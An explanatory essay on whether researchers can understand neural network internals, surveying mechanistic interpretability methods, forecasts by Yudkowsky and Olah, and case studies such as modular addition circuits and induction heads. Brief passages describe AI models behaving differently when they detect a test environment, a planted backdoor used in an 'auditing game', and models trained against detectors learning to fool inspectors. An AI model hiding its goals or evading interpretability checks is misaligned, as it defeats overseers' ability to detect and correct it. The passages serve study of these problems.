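# Whether neural network internals turned out to be intelligible to humans

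## What it means to understand the inside of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that uses a large collection of adjustable values, called weights, to turn one set of numbers into another. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the weights, but the rules the finished network uses to tell a cat from a dog or choose the next word of a sentence come out of training, and nobody knows in advance what they will be. Interpretability is the study of what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. In its most detailed branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the network's internal computations, whereas behavioural tests cover only inputs and outputs.

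A neural network can be fully open to inspection and still be hard to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines well enough. Training then sets millions of weights. A researcher can print all of them, along with every intermediate result for any picture, and so has a complete description of the computation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew no one who felt they understood how the processing worked.

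### From weights to output

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, replaces any negative number with zero. A ReLU neuron with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of zero will output 2 when the inputs are 3 and 4, and 0 when they are 1 and 4. That output is the neuron's activation. The word also covers any number, or list of numbers, that a network computes internally while processing one input. Many neurons side by side form a layer, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer. An image network starts with the brightness of pixels and, some layers later, produces a score for each category it can recognise.

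Training starts from random weights. A program repeatedly measures the network's error on examples, called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a language model, the loss is the average error of its next-word predictions. The loss on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30.

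This procedure doesn't label anything. A weight of 0.8 between two neurons means only that activity in the first raises activity in the second. We can read it as "wheels are evidence of a car" only if we know that the first neuron stands for wheels and the second for cars, and the file of weights doesn't record what neurons stand for. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found that once they had worked out what two neurons responded to, they could often read the weights between them as a sensible rule.

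### How a transformer works

Most recent interpretability research is about transformers, the kind of neural network used in current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama model, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The transformer then converts each token into a list of numbers, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This list is called the residual stream, and every layer of the model reads from it and adds to its values.

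A layer has two kinds of component. Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a "query" at the current token, compares it with a "key" at every token so far, and copies in a mixture of information weighted towards the best matches. It can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The second component, the MLP block, works on each token position separately. It multiplies the stream's numbers out into a much longer list, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries in that longer list are the neurons of a transformer. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer does this to the residual stream h:

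h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, another step converts the stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model makes this prediction at every position in the text. To write more than one token, it appends the token it chose and runs again.

The plus signs in those two lines make the model easier to analyse. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) emphasised that the final state is the starting list plus everything that every component has added, so a researcher can ask what each one contributed. Other features of the design make analysis harder. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as the stream has dimensions, so their outputs must share dimensions. MLP blocks also hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and in 2021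 Elhage and colleagues had made so little progress in understanding them that they studied small models without any.

### Neurons, directions, features and circuits

Some neurons have an obvious function. For example, InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations. In a residual stream with only two numbers, for example, one direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the stream holds (3, 4), multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 5, so the stream points strongly along the direction. If it holds (4, −3), the result is 0. A single neuron is the special case in which the pattern has one non-zero entry. Inside an MLP block, there is some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful, because the nonlinear function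 acts on each one separately. There is no such reason in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions there from the start.

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents. The network may represent it with a single neuron, a direction in its activation space, or a more complicated shape. InceptionV1 has features for places where fine texture meets a smooth surface, which seem to help it find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues had not expected these features, but found them simple once they saw them.

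Researchers define "feature" differently, and the definition affects any verdict on intelligibility. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word for representations that correspond to a concept people can interpret. This makes a network's features intelligible by definition and leaves open how much of the network they cover. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) prefer to count any unit that does not break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a person could name it, so a network could be full of features that mean nothing to anyone.

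A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars. Its incoming weights make it respond more strongly to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Those features and their weights make up a small circuit.

Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. Another in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three shared some subtle resemblance and found none, since images generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bonnets. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret, and so are the weights between them, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. A leading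 explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

### How researchers test an explanation

The easiest test is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate a unit most. Olah and colleagues went further with the curve neurons. They drew artificial curves, and they rotated photographs until one neuron stopped responding and a neighbouring one started. They also set weights by hand according to their theory of the circuit, and got a detector that behaved much like the original. Even so, they could not rule out that something else occasionally activates the neurons too. Top examples alone are far weaker evidence, because they show what accompanies a unit's activity but not how the rest of the network uses it.

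Ablation addresses the second point. The researcher switches a part off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and sees what the model then does worse. But one activation may carry several kinds of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that when a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Deleting an activation that matters for any of these does damage.

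Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift in the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris" shows that the activation carries information about the landmark. Using the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the first prompt instead would locate where the model represents the language. Lincroft and colleagues show that using a computer mouse to drag one internal state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower to the matching place in a prompt about the Colosseum changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

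In patching, copying an activation from a working run into a failing one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If two parts must both work for the answer to come out right, restoring either one alone achieves nothing, and a researcher who tried only that would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. If either part is enough on its own, breaking one at a time has no effect and leads to the same mistake. Real models do contain backup components. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70% of what an ablated part had contributed, so the part looked less than a third as important as it was.

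*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this blind spot for idealised cases, in which sites have simple linear connections and their joint effect is a polynomial of up to the third degree. Patching one site at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of possible effects when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. Whichever sites the researcher chooses, a patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts they tried.

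To measure how much of a component an explanation captures, researchers replace the component with the explanation's version of it and compare the model's loss with the component intact, removed, and replaced. Suppose these losses are 3.0, 5.0, and 3.4. Removing the component raises the loss by 2.0, and the substitute recovers 1.6 of that, or 80%. This score can easily make an explanation look better than it is. If the researchers remove the component in a cruder way that raises the loss to 13.0, the same substitute scores 96%.

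Researchers grade a circuit in a similar way, by how much of a behaviour it reproduces. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

### Four senses of "intelligible"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used "interpretable" to mean several different things without saying which. Among other meanings, he distinguished a model whose every part has an intuitive explanation from a model that a person can hold in mind all at once. He noted that a large enough decision tree may be harder to hold in mind than a compact neural network. Four senses of "interpretable" are worth distinguishing for the inside of a trained network.

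- A person can name the parts, saying of a neuron or direction what it responds to.
- A person can follow the computation from part to part, and interventions bear the story out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, asks for this and more: an explanation should point to particular components, assemble them into a circuit, hold on new examples and survive tests in which someone edits the parts.
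- A person can predict what the network will do on new inputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build their definition of understanding around this, and include arbitrary inputs. They also accept success at other practical goals, such as controlling the network.
- A person can account for the whole, with nothing important left over.

A researcher can give part of a network a plausible name without understanding how it works. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding them. Suppose that a researcher studies the "fish" unit in such a model by collecting the photographs that activate it most. Nearly all of them show a fish, so she labels it a fish detector. But she has the computation wrong, since she would assume the network is using fins and scales when it is using fingers.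 She may also wrongly predict that the unit will respond to a fish on a reef and not to an empty hand. Nor can she learn anything from the label about the rest of the network. Ablation would not reveal her mistake, because switching the unit off does stop the model from recognising fish. She would need to test pictures of hands without fish and of fish without hands, and to think of doing that she would already have to suspect the problem.

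Conversely, a model can be described exactly and still be too large for one person to hold in mind. Elhage and colleagues took the simplest transformer with attention, which has one layer and no MLP blocks, and rewrote it exactly as a set of tables. For any earlier token and the current one, the tables show how strongly the model attends to the earlier token and which next tokens become more likely as a result. They judged that no algorithmic mystery remained, and anyone with the tables could work out the model's prediction for any text. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has some 2.5 billion entries.

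Lillicrap and Kording would say that such a model still lacks the compact description that people ordinarily mean by understanding. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that networks trained on the everyday world would be more like Go, because so much of what they have to store is particular facts. For example, no general rule would let anyone work out that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns tend to hold them.

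## What researchers expected to find

Lillicrap and Kording only suspected that no short list of rules would describe a network trained on the everyday world. Many people went further. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that the conventional wisdom for decades had been that nobody could understand the inside of these models at all.

Part of that view goes back to the connectionists, the psychologists and computer scientists who modelled the mind with neural networks in the 1980s. They held that a network stores information across all its connections, so that each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. If so, researchers should not expect to find a single neuron for cars. But the network could still be intelligible, because a concept spread over a thousand neurons may correspond to a single direction in the space of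 their activations.

By 2020 the argument had become more specific. According to Olah and colleagues, some researchers took it for granted that meaningful neurons exist, while others thought the reported cases were mistakes. The sceptics argued that image networks respond mostly to texture, or to patterns people can't see, and that the features people can interpret matter less than the rest. The two sides also lacked the words to state their disagreement. For example, a neuron that responds to fur will respond to most pictures of dogs, and researchers had no agreed way to distinguish it from a neuron that detects dogs.

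### Forecasts of opacity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the bleakest forecasts. He argues that AI more capable than people will probably kill everyone. In September 2021 he took questions in an online chat, later published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He named Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, as one of the few people whose work was "on a pathway to anything important at all", but predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". Yudkowsky expected that when a dangerous system arrived, researchers would face "a completely inscrutable model", with an interesting picture of the attention in layer 47 but no idea whether the system was plotting to kill them.

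Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of the expectation that neural network internals would be hard for humans to understand. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster published in June 2022, he wrote in item 25 that we have no idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices and tensors of floating-point numbers". In item 33 he added that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He applied this to existing systems too. He thought the contents of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020, were "very likely, incredibly alien", and would not translate well into human thinking even if researchers could see past the numbers.

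Yudkowsky offered little argument for item 33. Later that year, *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) made a fuller case, based on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can give its future state without going through the steps in between. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without simulating those steps, so the solar system is reducible. Some ecologists think that ecosystems are irreducible, because their parts interact in so many ways and new niches keep appearing. The essay argued that an advanced AI acting in the world would probably resemble an ecosystem. If so, the most efficient way to find out what it will do would be to run it in the exact environment where it will act, and studying its internals would offer no shortcut. The essay cited as a warning the Human Brain Project, which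 spent $1.6 billion and made little progress towards a causally accurate model of a brain.

Even if this is right, irreducibility limits prediction more than explanation. The ecologists behind the idea add that people can often analyse and explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight. Some predictions also remain possible. A commenter on the essay pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether an AI is still in a test environment, and learn that the AI behaves very differently when they change the result. The author replied that such coarse predictions might be possible, but remained somewhat pessimistic about them.

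### Forecasts of legibility

In November 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described Olah's expectations in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that this was his own interpretation. Olah thought that with enough effort people could translate a neural network into code they understood. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would describe what the network really does. By contrast, most interpretability methods at the time only approximated a network's behaviour in particular cases.

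Olah also had a theory of how legibility changes as models improve. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat better ones are confusing, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. In stronger models, the concepts become clearer again. Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network. He expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human-level performance, after which they would use concepts that were still crisp but "quite alien".

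Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had reached a similar view before he knew of Olah's. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (2020), he guessed that even systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably use concepts people can understand. He expected still more intelligent systems to find better concepts that were alien to us, and suggested having the AIs we could still understand oversee them.

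Olah and Yudkowsky both expected neural networks to develop alien concepts at some point. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 very likely had them already, while Olah expected them only around or beyond human level.

In March 2020 Olah and colleagues published three claims about neural networks:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them.
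- Weights connect features to form circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. They called this universality.

Olah and colleagues modelled their list of claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues called their own claims speculative, but thought them worth stating strongly even if one turned out to be just as wrong.

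The researchers had much better evidence for the first two claims than for the third. After thousands of hours studying neurons, they believed that neurons, or in some cases other directions in activation space, were typically understandable. They had expected the connections between neurons to be a mess but found orderly structures. For example, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The two pathways run side by side through three layers, each inhibiting the other, and then feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. A cruder method, such as detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, could also have worked.

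The researchers had what they called anecdotal evidence for universality, having found a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several image networks. They thought research on circuits could continue even if universality proved mostly false, but researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. They believed all three claims held generally, though their examples came only from image networks.

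Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, has since become more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that polysemantic neurons, the main obstacle the group reported in 2020, mostly had ordinary and fixable causes.

None of the three claims explains how a person could get from millions of features to understanding the whole network. A 2023 essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gave one reason for hope, that work on image networks had found many patterns larger than a single circuit. By 2025 researchers openly disagreed about whether to keep trying. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, noted that Google DeepMind had announced in March that it was giving such work lower priority, and that a month later Amodei predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

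### Not yet understood, or impossible to understand

Almost everyone in the field accepts that we do not understand neural networks, which is a different claim from saying that nobody could. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI models. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Leo Gao, who did early interpretability work at OpenAI, agreed in 2024 that we don't understand how neural networks work. Both men were working to change that, so they are unlikely to have thought it impossible.

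Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell this story in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They also recall advising a large foundation, about a decade earlier, to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to, and they would still give that advice. Most of Yudkowsky's statements are consistent with it. "Far too late" is a forecast about the pace of research, and item 25 describes what people knew in 2022. Item 33 is a stronger claim, because better instruments wouldn't help much if a network's concepts had no human equivalents.

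John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought item 33 was the main source of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth wrote that if Yudkowsky were right, interpretability could offer only weak correlations that fail in new situations, however good the tools became.

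Yudkowsky's reply made a narrower claim than item 33. He wouldn't have been surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the world that it has to predict. He expected an AI's concepts about what to do to differ more from human ones, and concepts that depend on the AI's own workings to differ most. For example, people call a proof "easy to understand" partly because it takes them little effort. An AI that has nothing like effort might instead sort proofs by which of several methods works on them. Yudkowsky thought that human values, and the willingness to accept correction, depend heavily on such concepts, so by 2024 he expected the most alien concepts to be among those that matter most for safety. It's unclear whether he had changed his mind since 2022 or was explaining what he had always meant.

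Even *The limited upside of interpretability* allows that people might achieve a detailed causal understanding of a large model given enough time and computing power. These forecasters mostly expected understanding to come too late or to miss the important parts, and few called it impossible.

### Four predictions

Since the older expectation combines several claims, evidence against one can leave the others standing. The table splits it into four predictions.

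| Prediction | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No nameable units | A network's neurons and directions don't match properties that people can name. | Labels that cover a large share of the units and hold up on inputs chosen to break them |
| No followable computation | Even if the parts have names, nobody can trace how they produce the output. | Explanations that correctly predict what will happen when someone edits weights or swaps activations |
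| No legibility at scale | Methods that work on small networks fail on large and capable ones. | Success on leading models by the same tests, with no growth in the share left unexplained |
| No legibility where it matters for safety | People can't read the goals, plans or deceptions that would make a system dangerous. | Researchers finding a hidden goal that behavioural tests miss, even in a model that has an incentive to conceal it |

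Whether "no nameable units" is true depends on how much of a network people can label and how accurate the labels prove when tested. One curve detector refutes only the most extreme version of the claim, which hardly anyone holds. The test for "no followable computation" comes from Olah and colleagues, who wrote that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

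In 2019, Olah expected models to become easier to read as they improved, at least up to human level. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic and expect interpretability to fall further behind, because each new generation of models is usually much more complex than the last.

Olah's team at OpenAI had already devised a test suited to safety work, called the auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture of a dog and a cat together as a rifle. A second researcher must then use only interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the network's mistakes. This is still easier than the case Yudkowsky worries about, in which the network itself is hiding something.

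He has two further objections that would hold even if all four predictions were wrong. Developers could learn that a system plans to kill us and still not know how to build an equally capable one that doesn't. And if they train a model to avoid setting off a detector of bad thoughts, they partly reward bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Olah and his co-authors had similarly warned that a model trained using interpretability tools might learn to fool the people inspecting it.

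### How Yudkowsky and Soares answer newer findings

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a success that impressed Yudkowsky. In 2024 people noticed that language models would say 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had recorded which words and sentences most strongly activated each neuron in a small Llama model, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. Its researchers asked the Llama model which number was bigger, got the wrong answer, and looked up the neurons that had been most active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of those neurons' summaries mentioned the September 11 attacks, other dates, or Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly.

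Yudkowsky applauded at the end of the demonstration. He had never before seen anyone find an influence inside a language model's numbers and remove it to fix an error. But he noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line computer program, and that knowing something about what millions of neurons mean is different from knowing everything about one of them. His description is fair. The labels pointed to a cause of the error and the intervention supported them, which is evidence against the "no nameable units" view, but the experiment did not show how the model compares two numbers when it gets the answer right.

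Yudkowsky and Soares compare interpretability with what engineers understood about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers knew exactly what every number in it meant, and could predict with some confidence how changing one would change the program's behaviour. They put interpretability at less than a thousandth of that level, and between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to what it would need to tackle the big problems in AI. They say the first figure isn't a calculation, and the second is a guess that spans a factor of 100. Deep Blue is also a demanding standard. A researcher could fall far short of it and still learn whether a model is lying. Even Deep Blue's engineers had to run the program to find out its next move.

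Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that researchers have made no progress on how language models manage to talk like people, which no AI could do before. Yudkowsky turned a version of this into a testable forecast on the prediction market Manifold, under the title *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency…*. The answer is yes if someone has found something useful inside a language model that represents a kind of thinking researchers did not know about in 2006. He chose that year because it came before the rise of deep learning, and he decides the outcome himself. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, because programmers could already represent such facts by hand. Finding a map with spatial coordinates doesn't count either, nor does finding a standard statistical method that the model discovered for itself.

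These terms make it hard for any discovery to count. Researchers explain what they find in language their readers already know, and much of that language is older than 2006. If talking like a person takes a great many familiar operations working together, researchers could decode every one of them and Yudkowsky might still have to answer no. In May 2026 the market put the chance that he would answer yes at 26%.

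## Small networks taken apart completely

The prediction that nobody can follow a network's computation is easiest to test on networks small enough to examine in full. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers tried this in the 1990s on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The researchers grouped the networks' internal states and described the decision process as a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Since 2022, researchers have recovered more intricate algorithms from transformers.

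### Addition on a circle

The most complete example is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 gives 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add with a modulus of 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network quickly memorised the training pairs but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

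Nanda and colleagues worked out what the finished network does:

1. It turns each input into a point on a circle, so that a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products, using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine. This gives the position of the sum on the circle.
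3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)).
4. The network adds up these scores over a few frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a+b−c is zero or a multiple of the modulus, which is true only of the right answer. For 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7, the scores are:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
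|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 alone | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 added | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give a lead of less than 0.002, so it helps to have several. The trained network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

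The researchers first checked this account against the weights. The weights from the neurons to the answers lie almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) account for more than 90% of the variation in the neurons' activity.

The researchers then edited the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those frequencies lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the neurons' activity along the ten directions halved the loss. Deleting only that activity raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

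The account of individual neurons is less precise. A simple formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons, but fit the other 79 less well. However, the network did better when the researchers kept only the terms of each neuron's activity that their algorithm predicts, so the task doesn't require whatever else the neurons compute.

Knowing the algorithm also let them explain grokking. They measured how well the network performed at each stage of training using only the five frequencies. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, but performance on new pairs stayed flat during that time, so nobody could have detected the circuit from the network's accuracy. Performance jumped afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

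Sharkey and colleagues cite this network as an example of a model solving a problem differently than a person would, since people might add with simple carries and researchers understood the network's strategy only in retrospect. But anyone who knows school trigonometry can follow the strategy, so an unfamiliar method can still be intelligible.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on the same problem often learn different algorithms. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the algorithm described above, which they named the Clock. When they fixed the attention to weight all tokens equally, the network learned another algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

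A Pizza network also places the two inputs on a circle, and then takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the slice of the circle that the midpoint falls in. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs. The weakness is that opposite points have their midpoint at the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both end up there, although the answers are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

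A Pizza network's score for an answer contains a factor that a Clock network's lacks, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which lowers the network's confidence when the inputs a and b lie far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in their Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They also varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. As attention grew stronger, networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

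Many networks used neither. Across a wide range of settings, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The test for a clean circle was strict, but some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

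Later researchers have made some sense of this variety. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), work in 2025 unified all the known addition algorithms in a framework based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several different divisions. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks under several learning rules, and all of them fell on the Clock side of Zhong and colleagues' main measure. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric products in an image generator that receives pictures standing for two numbers and draws the picture for their sum. The generator's attention layers contain the separate sines and cosines, and its MLP blocks contain their products.

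Earlier researchers had reported that networks doing multiplication use all frequencies with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* describes a clock-like algorithm that works on discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. A network that computes this way looks disorderly when the numbers are listed in their usual order, but much simpler when they are listed by exponent. Researchers who find no structure in a network may therefore only be using the wrong coordinates.

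### Induction heads

Researchers have also traced simple algorithms in networks that process text. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, continue a pattern that has already appeared. Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next word, in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "sat" copies information about the word before it. The residual stream at "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
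2. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to the first "sat".
3. The head copies "sat" into the prediction.

The induction mechanism takes at least two layers, because the induction head depends on what the previous-token head has written. It also works on sequences the model has never seen, including random tokens, so researchers often test for induction heads by repeating a random sequence and checking where each head attends.

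*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) claimed more broadly that these heads play a major part in how language models of all sizes learn from the text in front of them, beyond literal copying. Its evidence is more direct for small models than for large ones. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explained how the heads form in a simplified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that three of those dimensions account for the formation of the head.

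### A circuit for choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a harder case, a behaviour that GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, had learned from ordinary text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". It gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences of this kind.

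Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, replacing the signal along one path at a time with the signal from a sentence with three unrelated names. They found a circuit of 26 heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads provide the same information through a different mechanism. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads use this information to make the next group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

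The induction heads in this circuit pass information about where a name occurred to later heads, rather than predicting the next word as they do in the usual account. So a component's label may correctly describe its best-known job but not what it does in a particular computation.

The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked "John" above the correct answer, "Mary," 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. They conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

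To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit explains, the researchers compared the scores the model gives the two names before converting them into probabilities. The full model favours the right name by 3.56 on average. With everything outside the circuit replaced by average values, the circuit reached 87% of that margin, a figure called its faithfulness.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete. If it contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should reduce their performance equally. This was roughly true for randomly chosen heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two scores 3.09 apart, almost as large as the original effect. Redundancy partly explains this. When they switched off all the name movers, performance fell by only 5% because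 backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without these backups came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the main circuit did, but was easier to prove incomplete, so a worse explanation can have a high faithfulness score.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders questioned the 87% figure. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, at particular positions in the sentence. Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable choices. When they cut individual connections between components, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score fell when they used values from another sentence instead of averages, and also when they made replacements at every position. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

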